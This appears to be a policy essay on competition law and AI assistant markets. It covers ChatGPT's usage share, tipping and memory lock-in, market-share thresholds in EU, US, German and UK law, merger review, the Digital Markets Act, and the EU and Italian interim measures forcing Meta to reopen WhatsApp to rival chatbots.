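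These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. They do suggest that many of Gemini's users don't use it much. Google claims that Gemini has a billion monthly users, roughly as many as ChatGPT, but a person who opens both apps is counted in both totals. The referral figure could exaggerate ChatGPT's lead if Gemini shows fewer links or its users click on fewer of them. Visit counts are probably the best guide to where people do most of their chatting, though a one-line question and an hour's work can each count as one visit.

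It is also unclear which products belong to the market. An assistant that answers factual questions competes with search engines, where Google leads. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a usage report that dropped its comparison of the two because it was no longer reliable. If search engines and assistants are one market, ChatGPT's share is much smaller than 81 per cent.

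The market for AI assistants may tip towards one firm because assistants are beginning to store information about their users. An assistant with a record of a person's work, family and past conversations is more useful to that person than one without it, and switching to another would mean starting again. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study from the think tank cep, call personalised systems that act on a user's behalf the next competitive frontier.

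But an assistant's memory of its users would not tip the market by itself. It makes the assistant better for existing users but not for newcomers, so it raises switching costs for every firm's customers and could freeze market shares where they are. Tipping would also require something that attracts new users. Data from all users might do this if the maker can use it to improve the product for everyone, and so might third-party applications. According to MIT Sloan, network effects are starting to appear in generative AI as users attract these applications.

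The cost of developing models also favours large firms. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition among the leading developers but expected economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration.

Firms that already own a phone system, a browser or an office suite can give their customers an assistant without persuading anyone to download it. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that tipping and lock-in are most likely among products close to the consumer, particularly where models are built into mobile operating systems. Internet Explorer, which came with Windows, beat Netscape this way. For now, this advantage helps Google more than OpenAI, because Google owns Android and Chrome. If ChatGPT's memory feature keeps OpenAI's users from leaving while distribution brings Google new ones, the market could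 end up with two large firms, as the browser market did.

The generative AI market may not tip towards one firm. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the internet markets that tipped in the 2000s and finds the main causes of tipping weak or absent. People mostly use an assistant alone, so they don't need their friends to use the same one. Developers find it harder to learn from conversations than from clicks on search results. The better assistants also cost money, so a rival can offer a lower price. This point about price is weaker for the many people who use free versions.

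OpenAI's technical lead did not last either. By autumn 2024, several companies' models had matched or beaten its GPT-4 on a widely used test of general knowledge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had reportedly trained for a tenth of the cost. Küsters and Kullas report that the use of efficient models that anyone can download has increased dramatically since 2024. Cheap models make it easier to launch an assistant, but not to attract customers. ChatGPT still had over 81 per cent of visits in September 2026, long after its rivals had caught up technically, which suggests that habit or reputation protects it.

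Asoni and colleagues also surveyed organisations in May 2025. About 80 per cent of the 281 that answered the relevant question used more than one underlying model, and 38 per cent used at least four. Only 0.5 per cent of the people on the Harvard institute's mailing list used for the survey replied, so respondents may be unusually interested in AI. An organisation also counts as multi-homing if its lawyers use one assistant and its programmers another, even if nobody uses both. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that ordinary consumers use more than one model.

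Three of the paper's authors work for the consultancy Charles River Associates and have advised technology firms on competition cases, including Microsoft on the investigations into its partnership with OpenAI. Another, Farronato of Harvard, joined an advisory council at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, after the research was done. These industry ties are a reason for an authority to collect its own figures, though they don't make the survey wrong.

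### What an authority should do while it is unsure

In *Regulating Competition in Generative AI* (2024), competition-law scholars Bostoen and van der Veer separate three questions: where the market is heading, when to act, and which legal tools to use. Someone may expect a market to tip towards one firm and still think it too early to restrict any firm, because nobody can yet tell which conduct is causing it to tip.

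The argument for acting early draws on the history of search. *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI* (van der Veer and Bostoen, 2024) describes how Google became dominant in the early 2000s, but the European Commission began investigating only in 2010 and issued its first decision in 2017. By then remedies were unlikely to work. The argument against is that new technology can revive competition by itself, and that early rules may burden small challengers more than the leader. The paper concluded in February 2024 that authorities should enforce existing law and study the industry, but that stricter regulation would be premature.

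*AI* (2026), an article by the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon, reaches a similar conclusion two years later. It reflects on a closed-door discussion among competition specialists and describes it as unclear whether chatbots retain users as strongly as operating systems and app stores did. The article expects investment to reach a trillion dollars worldwide in 2026. This spending looks like healthy competition, but firms may also be racing for the profits that follow once a market has tipped.

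The article treats tipping itself as less of a concern than a firm winning for the wrong reason, for example by tying its assistant to a product people already depend on. It warns that this would be extremely difficult to correct afterwards, but also suggests that authorities could still make rival services work together after a market has tipped. Both could be true if making services work together restores some choice but doesn't bring back the firms that have gone. In that case, waiting is riskier than the article's generally cautious tone implies.

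The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority found in 2025 that the risk of tipping was clear for the models behind these assistants but its size was not. The usage figures for 2026 point to a heavily concentrated market for assistants. They are not enough to show that ChatGPT's lead is sustaining itself, and so they justify scrutiny but not yet restriction on the ground of tipping alone. An authority could start by requiring the largest providers to report, every quarter:

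1. how many people in the country used an assistant for the first time, and which one they chose;
2. how many regular users stopped, and how many of those had turned on the memory feature;
3. how many reached the assistant through a default or a pre-installed app;
4. which exclusive distribution deals the provider has signed, and when they expire.

The authority would need its own survey of how people divide their time between assistants, since no single provider can see that. If most newcomers chose the same assistant for several quarters in a row and few regular users left it, the authority would have good reason to prepare a remedy before total shares moved much further. Letting users take their stored memories to a rival would be an obvious candidate, because it makes leaving easier without taking the product away from anyone.

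## Know what market-share thresholds do in competition law

A company with 30 per cent of a market can use an EU exemption for its agreements with distributors. If it buys a sizeable rival in the United States, a court may presume that the merger is illegal, because the combined share is above 30 per cent. Yet American courts would almost never call the same company a monopolist. A threshold means little until one knows its legal effect, and there are four possibilities:

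1. It opens jurisdiction. Many authorities may examine a merger only if the companies' turnover, market share or purchase price is high enough.
2. It creates a safe harbour. A company below the threshold can expect the authority to leave it alone.
3. It shifts the burden of proof. A company above the threshold has to show that it is harmless, where otherwise the authority would have to show that it is harmful.
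4. It establishes an element of liability. A high share helps to prove monopoly power, but the authority must also prove that the company misused it.

The EU's exemption for distribution agreements is a typical safe harbour. It applies if neither the supplier nor the distributor has more than 30 per cent of its market, and it excludes the worst restrictions, such as fixing resale prices. Rivals who agree on prices break the law whatever their market share.

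### Dominance and monopoly power

EU law lets a company become dominant through its own merits but forbids it to abuse that position. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the EU's Court of Justice held that a very large market share, held for some time, is in itself evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. In *AKZO* (1991), the court applied this to a share of 50 per cent. The company can try to rebut the presumption of dominance, for example by showing that rivals could easily expand.

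The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted in September, keep the 50 per cent figure. Between 40 and 50 per cent, the number and strength of the company's rivals matter more. In *United Brands* (1978), the court upheld a finding of dominance in bananas at 40 to 45 per cent. Below 40 per cent, the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely but still possible, for example if customers depend on the company or its rivals cannot produce much more. The law firm Freshfields welcomed the change from an earlier draft, which had suggested that companies with very low shares might be dominant.

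German law sets its presumption of dominance lower, at 40 per cent. The Federal Cartel Office still has to investigate, so the presumption matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Germany also presumes that three or fewer companies are jointly dominant if they have half the market, and five or fewer if they have two thirds. A rule like this would suit a market for AI assistants with two large firms instead of one.

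American courts require a higher market share. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand held that over 90 per cent of the market for aluminium ingot was enough for a monopoly. He doubted that 60 or 64 per cent would be enough, and was certain that 33 per cent would not. Later courts have rarely found monopoly power below 50 per cent and have usually looked for about 70 per cent or more. Google's share was about 90 per cent when a federal court found in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

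The market-share threshold is lower for attempted monopolisation, which US law treats as a separate offence. Under *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), a plaintiff must prove three elements: anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise, and a dangerous probability of success. In *M&M Medical Supplies* (1992), a federal appeals court gave rough market-share figures for the third element. It would normally reject claims against companies with a share below 30 per cent, usually reject those between 30 and 50 per cent, and accept those above 50 per cent if the plaintiff proved the other two elements.

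American law thus accepts a smaller market share when there is proof of intent, and EU law accepts one when there is proof that rivals are weak. A regulator who wants to act on an AI product at low adoption should likewise expect to need other evidence about the product or its maker, and more of it the lower the adoption.

### Mergers

Courts and authorities apply lower market-share thresholds to mergers than to monopoly, partly because a merger is easier to stop than to reverse. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a proposed merger would have given two banks at least 30 per cent of commercial banking in the Philadelphia area. The US Supreme Court held that a merger creating such a large share, and significantly increasing concentration, was presumed illegal unless clear evidence showed that it was unlikely to harm competition. The court wanted to spare judges an elaborate economic inquiry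 in every case and to help businesses predict whether a merger would be legal.

The two US competition agencies still use the 30 per cent figure, together with a measure of concentration called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares, so it runs from almost 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose five AI assistants have 40, 25, 20, 14 and 1 per cent of a market. The index is

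40² + 25² + 20² + 14² + 1² = 2,822

If the leader buys the company with 14 per cent, it becomes

54² + 25² + 20² + 1² = 3,942

The index has risen by 1,120, twice the product of the two companies' shares (2 × 40 × 14). Under guidelines the agencies issued in 2023, they presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company a market share above 30 per cent. They would presume this merger illegal on either ground.

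If the leader instead buys the company with 1 per cent of the market, the index rises by only 80 and the presumption doesn't apply. The agencies can still challenge the purchase, but they have to build the whole case themselves, even though the small company may have been the only one with a product good enough to overtake the leader.

After the change of government in Washington, the Federal Trade Commission kept the 2023 guidelines. Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman in 2025, wrote that February that it would use them until the agencies adopted any revisions. He described them as largely a restatement of earlier guidelines and case law. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* criticised the decision and called an approach based on market shares anachronistic. Shares are a crude guide to a merger's effect on prices, but the companies can rebut the presumption, and they know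 more about their own business than the agencies do.

The EU is revising its market-share thresholds for mergers, and the new guidelines will apply to deals notified from January 2027, according to EUbusiness's *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The April 2026 draft classed shares below 10 per cent as low, from 25 per cent as material, from 40 per cent as high and from 50 per cent as very high, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines*. Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU* (2026) reports that the draft also included a safe harbour at 25 per cent for mergers between competitors. Companies should check these figures against the adopted text before relying on them.

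An authority has to find out about a merger before it can assess it, and most authorities use turnover to decide which mergers companies must report. The main EU test requires companies to notify a merger if their combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU, unless each company makes over two thirds of its EU sales in the same member state. The test doesn't use market share, so two very large companies in unrelated industries have to notify even though their merger may not affect competition.

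Turnover thresholds miss young companies that have many users but little revenue. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users but had made only roughly $10 million in revenue the year before, too little for the deal to meet the EU's turnover test. The European Commission reviewed the deal only because the merger laws of three member states applied and Facebook asked for a single review in Brussels. The Commission approved it.

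Germany responded in 2017 with a threshold based on price. Companies may now have to report a deal worth more than €400 million to the regulator even if the target has hardly any sales, as long as it has substantial operations in Germany. Austria set a similar threshold at €200 million. The United States has long used deal value as its main test. Its threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, although the smaller deals above it also have to meet a test of company size. A high price for a company with few sales suggests that the buyer expects the company to become important or a threat.

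Britain chose a different solution. Since January 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to review a purchase by any company with at least 33 per cent of a British market and £350 million of British turnover, however small the target is. The target must have some link to Britain, but it needs no turnover there.

Thresholds written for purchases may not cover other kinds of deals. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, and licensed its models without buying the company. The UK's CMA decided that this counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

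A low market share does not guarantee that a small deal under review will be cleared. According to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, a company with no market share can still be an important competitive force, for example because of its research or access to data. The draft guidelines also proposed an "innovation shield" to protect harmless purchases of start-ups. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the shield could cover such a purchase even above the usual share limits, provided that the buyer was neither the largest firm in the market nor a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act.

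### Thresholds based on size

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022, avoids arguments about market share by counting users and money. It imposes a list of duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms businesses need in order to reach customers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

| What the company must have | How the Act measures it |
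|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway to customers | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user figures reached in each of the last three years |

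A company that reaches the thresholds has to report it, and must then prove that its service is not an important gateway if it wants to avoid the rules. Apple and Microsoft did this in February 2024, when the European Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service were not important gateways, although all four had reached the user thresholds. Bing, for example, had only a few per cent of searches. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that it was a challenger to established companies, but the EU's General Court rejected its case in July 2024.

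The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds. Two months after deciding not to designate Bing, it designated iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had too few users to trigger the presumption but eleven times the required number of business users.

User numbers are a proxy for gatekeeper power, which is harder to measure. De Streel (2020) explained in *Digital Markets Act* that a platform acts as a gatekeeper when its customers rarely use competing platforms and have little ability or reason to. Businesses can then reach those customers only through the platform. An AI assistant with 45 million users gives its owner far less power if each of them also uses three others than if they use only that one. The Digital Markets Act also applies only to listed types of service, including search engines and virtual assistants, so an AI product has to fit one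 of them before its number of users matters.

Britain relies more on judgement. Under a 2024 law, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity. Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations* sets out the two main conditions: substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance. The CMA must look at least five years ahead when assessing market power. The law sets no minimum market share. It does require a turnover of more than £1 billion in Britain or £25 billion worldwide, but passing that test only makes a company eligible for designation and does not prove that it meets either condition.

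The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025. More than 90 per cent of British searches took place on Google, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Google search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results and its conversational AI Mode. It excludes the Gemini assistant because the CMA found that people seldom used it as a search engine. The CMA (2025) promised to keep the exclusion under review.

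The CMA's decision to exclude Gemini may have gone out of date quickly. Within a year, Google was claiming a billion monthly Gemini users worldwide. The CMA had based the exclusion on how many people used Gemini to search, which that total doesn't show. The figure is therefore a reason to measure search use again, but it doesn't prove that the CMA was wrong.

The CMA has meanwhile regulated some of Google's use of AI through the search designation. In June 2026, it ordered Google to give publishers effective control over how generative AI uses their search content (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). It had opened the investigation on 14 January 2025 (CMA, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, 2025), so it took nearly seventeen months to impose this duty in a market where Google's power was hardly in doubt.

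### How market shares mislead

Market share depends on which products count as part of the market. In *Alcoa*, the company's share was over 90 per cent if the court ignored recycled aluminium, which made it a monopolist, and 64 per cent if the court included it, which made its status doubtful. The trial judge had included recycled aluminium but excluded the ingot that Alcoa used in its own factories, which brought the share for the same years down to 33 per cent, clearly too low for a monopoly.

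Authorities usually define a market by asking whether customers would switch to other products if the price rose slightly, often by 5 or 10 per cent, and stayed there. If enough would switch to make the increase unprofitable, the market includes those other products too. This test can fail when a company has already used its market power to raise prices. In 1956 the US Supreme Court decided that du Pont, which made about 75 per cent of American cellophane, had no monopoly because cellophane was less than 20 per cent of flexible packaging. Critics argued that customers saw other wrappings as substitutes only because du Pont's price was already so high. The European Commission warns against this error, which economists call the cellophane fallacy.

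For a free product, an authority can ask whether users would leave if the quality dropped slightly. It also has to choose how to measure market share, and the Commission accepts users, transactions or intensity of use. The choice could decide a case about ChatGPT, whose share in 2026 was just under 50 per cent on one measure and above 81 per cent on another. The lower figure is below the threshold for the *AKZO* presumption, and the higher one is above the 70 to 80 per cent that an EU court treated as a clear sign of dominance in *Hilti* (1991).

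A case can also take so long that the market changes before the ruling. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 for monopolising personal social networking. In November 2025 a judge ruled against the agency, which had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling. He found that Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube, which the agency had left out of its definition of the market. The ruling doesn't settle whether Meta had a monopoly earlier, so the case may have come too late.

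Rules that wait for a lasting position also let a fast-growing product become part of people's lives before they apply. Under the Digital Markets Act, a service normally has to stay above the user thresholds for three years before the gatekeeper presumption applies. In that time, a product spreading as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa would go from 10 per cent of its potential users to about 69 per cent. The three-year condition helps the Commission avoid designating a company because of a passing fashion, and the Commission can use other powers to designate a company that it expects to become entrenched.

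High shares can overstate a company's market power. When Microsoft bought Skype in 2011, the two companies had over 80 per cent of consumer video calls on Windows computers. The European Commission approved the deal, and in *Cisco* (2013) the General Court agreed that large shares in a young, fast-growing market might not last. These shares did not last, and Microsoft closed Skype in 2025. But a company can still be dominant in a young market. In *France Télécom* (2007) the same court upheld a finding of dominance in French home broadband, even though that market was still growing quickly. The Commission now gives high shares in such markets less weight unless they have remained stable.

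### Looking and condemning

Authorities need much less to start an examination than to stop a deal or punish a company:

| Area of law | What is enough to look | What the authority must prove to condemn |
|---|---|---|
| EU mergers | €5 billion of combined turnover, with €250 million each in the EU for two companies | The merger would significantly impede competition |
| US mergers | Usually a deal worth more than $133.9 million | The merger may substantially lessen competition, which courts can presume above 30 per cent |
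| EU dominance | A reasonable suspicion, at any share | Dominance, usually at 40 per cent or more, and abuse |
| US monopolisation | A reasonable suspicion, at any share | Monopoly power, usually well above 50 per cent, and exclusionary conduct |
| UK digital markets | Turnover of £1 billion in Britain or £25 billion worldwide, and grounds to suspect strategic market status | Breach of a duty that the CMA imposed after designation |

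The gap is clearest in EU merger control, which has put thousands of companies through review. Over ten years the European Commission approved more than 99 per cent of the mergers it reviewed and cleared 95 per cent without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026). These figures understate the effect of the reviews, since companies withdraw some deals that look likely to fail and never propose others. The reviews that ended without conditions were false alarms, but most of them meant only some paperwork and a few weeks' delay for the companies.

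An authority dealing with an AI risk should copy this gap but not the percentages. Courts chose 40, 50 or 70 per cent as signs of power over rivals and customers, not as estimates of the share at which doctors lose a skill or banks begin to fail together. An AI supplier with 5 per cent of a national market is far from dominant, but if its customers include most of the country's hospitals, the health ministry already has good reason to ask how they would manage without it.

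## Use the powers that allow action before a firm is dominant

Most competition rules on how a single company behaves apply only once it is dominant, and by then its rivals may be gone. A few laws let an authority restrict a company sooner, without showing that it has a high market share. They require other evidence, such as conduct that keeps customers away from rivals, dominance in a neighbouring market, or good reason to expect that the company will soon be very hard to displace.

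These powers protect competition. They can keep alternatives on the market, which makes an AI harm easier to undo, but they don't address a product that hurts its users while it still has many competitors.

### Germany's ban on conduct that could tip a market

In 2018 Germany's economics ministry asked four academics whether competition law took effect too late in digital markets. *Modernizing the Law on Abuse of Market Power in the Digital Age* (Haucap, Kerber and colleagues, 2019) summarises their advice. The academics opposed lowering the threshold for intervention in all markets, partly because this would leave companies unsure what was legal. They made an exception for markets with strong network effects, where a company that is not yet dominant can push the market towards monopoly by making it harder for customers to switch or to use competing services at the same time.

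Haucap and colleagues preferred to risk too much enforcement in these markets because wrongly forbidding an exclusive contract is easier to correct than wrongly allowing one. An authority can lift a mistaken ban later, and the company can offer the contract again. If the authority wrongly allows the contract and the market tips, competition is very hard to restore. They also wanted companies to have a defence, so that a platform could keep restricting multi-homing if it showed that multi-homing made its service less efficient, even if the market then tipped.

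The German parliament added Section 20(3a) to the competition act in January 2021. It applies if:

1. a company has superior market power, meaning a clear advantage over its competitors, which may fall short of dominance;
2. its market is a network or brings different groups together, as a property website does with estate agents and home-seekers;
3. it impedes competitors from building up network effects of their own;
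4. this creates a serious risk of significantly restricting competition on the merits, which means competition through better products and prices.

The academics proposed banning only conduct likely to promote tipping. The law goes further and does not mention tipping. According to Hausfeld's *First practical experiences with the private enforcement of the German ‘tipping paragraph’*, the legislators thought it too difficult to predict when a market would tip, so they banned the risky conduct without waiting for signs that tipping had begun.

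The first case followed within three months. ImmoScout, by far Germany's leading property website, gave estate agents 10 per cent off their monthly fee if they listed 95 per cent of their properties only on ImmoScout for the first seven days. A large share of listings are taken down within a week, so rival websites would have received mostly the less popular ones. Home-seekers would have had less reason to visit those websites, and estate agents less reason to advertise on them.

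The Regional Court of Berlin banned the discount in April 2021 at the request of a competitor, Immowelt. ImmoScout changed the condition to 75 per cent of listings for 14 days, and the court banned that in December. ImmoScout then let agents switch the obligation off, but in February 2022 the court banned this version too, because the option might tempt hesitant agents to try the discount and stay with it. ImmoScout withdrew its appeal after the appeal court said it intended to reject it. This made the April judgment the first final ruling under the new provision, according to Frontier Economics' *First final judgement based on new tipping paragraph in German competition law*.

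The judges did not ask for much economic evidence, and neither side in the first case used competition economists. The appeal court wanted more than a hypothetical risk, but Immowelt did not have to show that the market had begun to tip. The court also protected companies that win users with a better service. It suggested asking whether the conduct would make business sense even if it obstructed no one. The lower court was stricter in the last of the three injunctions, treating any obstruction of multi-homing as inherently unfair.

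Hausfeld, the law firm that represented Immowelt, calls the provision a powerful tool, but the ImmoScout cases were a fairly easy test of it. ImmoScout's lead was so large that the court could have considered the ordinary rules on dominance instead, so nobody yet knows how judges would treat a company with 20 per cent of a market. It is also unclear whether the market would have tipped without the injunctions.

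Section 20(3a) covers only networks and markets with several groups of users, so it may not apply to an AI assistant that people use alone. An assistant that connects people to shops or to other companies' apps would be closer to ImmoScout. If its maker paid app developers to stay off rival assistants, a German court could stop the payments early. But Section 20(3a) doesn't give competitors a right to use the leader's own network, and several AI companies lost that kind of access in the WhatsApp case.

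### Interim measures and the WhatsApp case

Interim measures are binding orders that a regulator makes during an investigation to prevent serious and irreparable harm before the investigation ends. The European Commission can impose them if it makes a preliminary finding of infringement and finds an urgent risk of such harm to competition. In an abuse of dominance case, the company still has to be dominant, but a provisional finding of dominance is enough.

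In May 2022 Meta opened WhatsApp's business interface, through which companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users, to businesses of all sizes. AI assistants soon used it to reach people inside the app. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, Luzia joined in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024 Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies to users. On 15 October 2025 it announced terms that would ban these assistants starting 15 January 2026 and leave only its own, Meta AI.

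Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was abusing its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November it extended the case to the new terms. Its reasons for urgency included the "exponential" growth of AI assistants and Meta's exclusive access to an enormous number of users, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* puts the number of WhatsApp users in Italy at 37 million.

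On 24 December the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy, three weeks before the ban was due to take full effect. It found that the ban might cause serious and irreparable harm to competition in AI chatbots while the investigation continued (*A576*, 2025).

The authority also found that messages from AI chatbots made up less than 1 per cent of WhatsApp's traffic (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, 2025, *WhatsApp ordered by Italy to suspend ban on AI chatbots*). OpenAI had offered to contribute to Meta's costs and got no answer. Both facts weaken Meta's argument that pressure on its systems justified the ban, but they don't show whether the assistants needed WhatsApp. One per cent of WhatsApp's messages could be most of a small assistant's business but a trivial part of ChatGPT's. An authority would have to find out what share of each assistant's users came through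 WhatsApp.

The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 for the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It sent Meta its objections on 9 February 2026, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*. Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee in March and offered them a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Neither offer satisfied the Commission, which issued its order on 9 June.

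The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out provisional findings that Meta had been dominant in consumer messaging apps in the EEA since at least January 2023 and was abusing that dominance, first by banning the assistants and then by charging a fee that had the same effect. The Commission also provisionally found that Meta's conduct risked serious damage to competition while smaller companies could still challenge large ones. It gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. A company that disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its yearly turnover.

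The Commission did not find Meta dominant in AI assistants, where ChatGPT was far ahead. The order protects that new market from the power Meta holds in an older one. An authority can copy this approach when a company that is clearly dominant in another market shuts rivals out of a new AI market. It can't use the approach against a start-up whose assistant is about to take over the new market, because the start-up isn't dominant in any market yet.

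Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, warned in Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, that without the order "the market could have tipped" by the end of the investigation. The legal test requires only a risk, and she did not claim that tipping had begun. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest.

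The Commission's WhatsApp case depends on a fairly new legal argument. EU courts traditionally made a dominant company share an asset only if rivals could not do without it. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this rule in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. It held that if a dominant company built a platform for others to use, refusing access could be an abuse even if rivals could do without it. The Commission similarly described WhatsApp's interface as built for third parties and previously open to them.

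The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

Meta's main public objection was to the price. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it said that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. This objection has some force. Schrepel notes that the Commission had never before set a price of zero in an order against abuse of dominance, and that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful. Meta had let the assistants reply free of charge for less than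 a year, and may now have to do so for three years.

Ferrari and Hirst (2026) reported in August that Meta had gone to court to challenge an interim EU antitrust order targeting WhatsApp (*Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). An appeal does not by itself suspend an EU order.

Two earlier orders suggest what the judges may look for. In 2019, less than four months after opening its case, the Commission ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop enforcing contract terms that encouraged six makers of television boxes and modems to buy almost only from it. (The press release on Meta misprints the year as 2009.) Broadcom later agreed to lasting changes, so the courts never ruled on the order.

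In 2001, by contrast, the Commission ordered IMS Health to license to competitors a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales. A court suspended the order within months because there was a serious dispute over whether IMS had to share its copyright, and because the licences might do IMS lasting damage. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this defeat helps explain why the Commission did not use the power again for nearly two decades.

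IMS had to do something it had always refused to do, while Broadcom only had to stop doing something. Ribera presented the WhatsApp order as the less demanding kind, since it requires Meta "to go back to what they were doing". An authority that wants an early order to survive in court should require as little as possible, preferably something the company did voluntarily until recently.

Regulatory action should also be quick. Italy's order came ten weeks after Meta announced its policy, before anyone in Italy had lost access. The Commission's order came almost eight months after the announcement, when the assistants had already spent nearly five months shut out or facing a fee.

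### Naming a gatekeeper before it is entrenched

The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper before its position is entrenched, if the company can be expected to reach that position soon. The company must still meet the Act's other two conditions, on market impact and access to customers, so a product that few people use does not qualify.

An emerging gatekeeper has fewer duties than an established one. The Commission may impose only those duties from a short list that are necessary to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. The list includes letting users take their data elsewhere and not making it unreasonably hard to cancel. These duties would suit an AI assistant whose memory of its users discourages them from leaving. Before imposing them, the Commission must carry out a market investigation, which it aims to finish within twelve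 months.

By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, according to the German government's *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a report on a related national power. All seven were large and well established, and the Commission had designated none of them as an emerging gatekeeper. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers products like ChatGPT. Legislators agreed on its list of services before ChatGPT existed, and Houthoff concludes that AI assistants do not fall squarely within it.

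The Commission considered a much broader power in 2020, the "new competition tool". Its widest version would have let the Commission impose remedies on a market at risk of tipping without finding that any company was dominant or had broken the law. Later that year, the Commission dropped the plan for a separate law and put a narrower power to investigate markets into the Digital Markets Act. Germany adopted a similar power in 2023, but its authority must find a significant and continuing disruption of competition, so the power is better suited to markets where competition has already been disrupted.

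Section 19a, the power that the German report evaluates, lets the Federal Cartel Office designate a company as being of paramount importance across many markets. The office can then ban certain conduct by that company, even in markets the company does not yet dominate. It has designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. One case concerned Google Automotive Services, which bundles maps, an app store and a voice assistant for car makers. In April 2025 Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to license each part separately, so that a car maker could combine Google's maps with another company's assistant.

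The German government claims that this came just in time, before the market tipped. Its report gives no market shares, and a government has an interest in praising its own law. The report also claims that Section 19a is faster, which is easier to check. Completed conduct cases took the authority an average of two years and two months. The report compares this with an older case about Facebook's use of data, which took more than eight and a half years, including the time in court. The authority's own part of that case took two years and eleven months, so the gain so far is about nine months per case. That gain comes after a first step that takes more than a year but need not be repeated for five years.

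### How American law protects young rivals

American law has protected small rivals from a monopolist without requiring proof that they would have succeeded. Microsoft had over 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on ordinary PCs when the US government sued it. Netscape's browser and the programming technology Java could not replace Windows, but if developers had written programs for them, people could have run those programs on any computer and would have needed Windows less.

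In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court asked whether excluding young threats like Netscape and Java was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Microsoft's monopoly, and whether the two reasonably counted as threats at the time. It answered yes to both. Because of Microsoft's own conduct, nobody could know how far the two would have got, so the court made Microsoft bear the uncertainty.

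The court was more cautious about the remedy. It overturned an order to split Microsoft in two and wanted clearer proof that the illegal conduct had preserved the monopoly before a judge imposed such a drastic remedy.

In *Nascent Competitors* (2020), the law professors Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu apply the same reasoning to acquisitions. A start-up's chance of displacing a monopolist is uncertain and may be small, but if it would have succeeded, customers lose a great deal when the monopolist buys it. Hemphill and Wu argue that authorities should act despite the uncertainty, and that the buyer's own plans are useful evidence because the buyer often understands the threat better than outsiders do.

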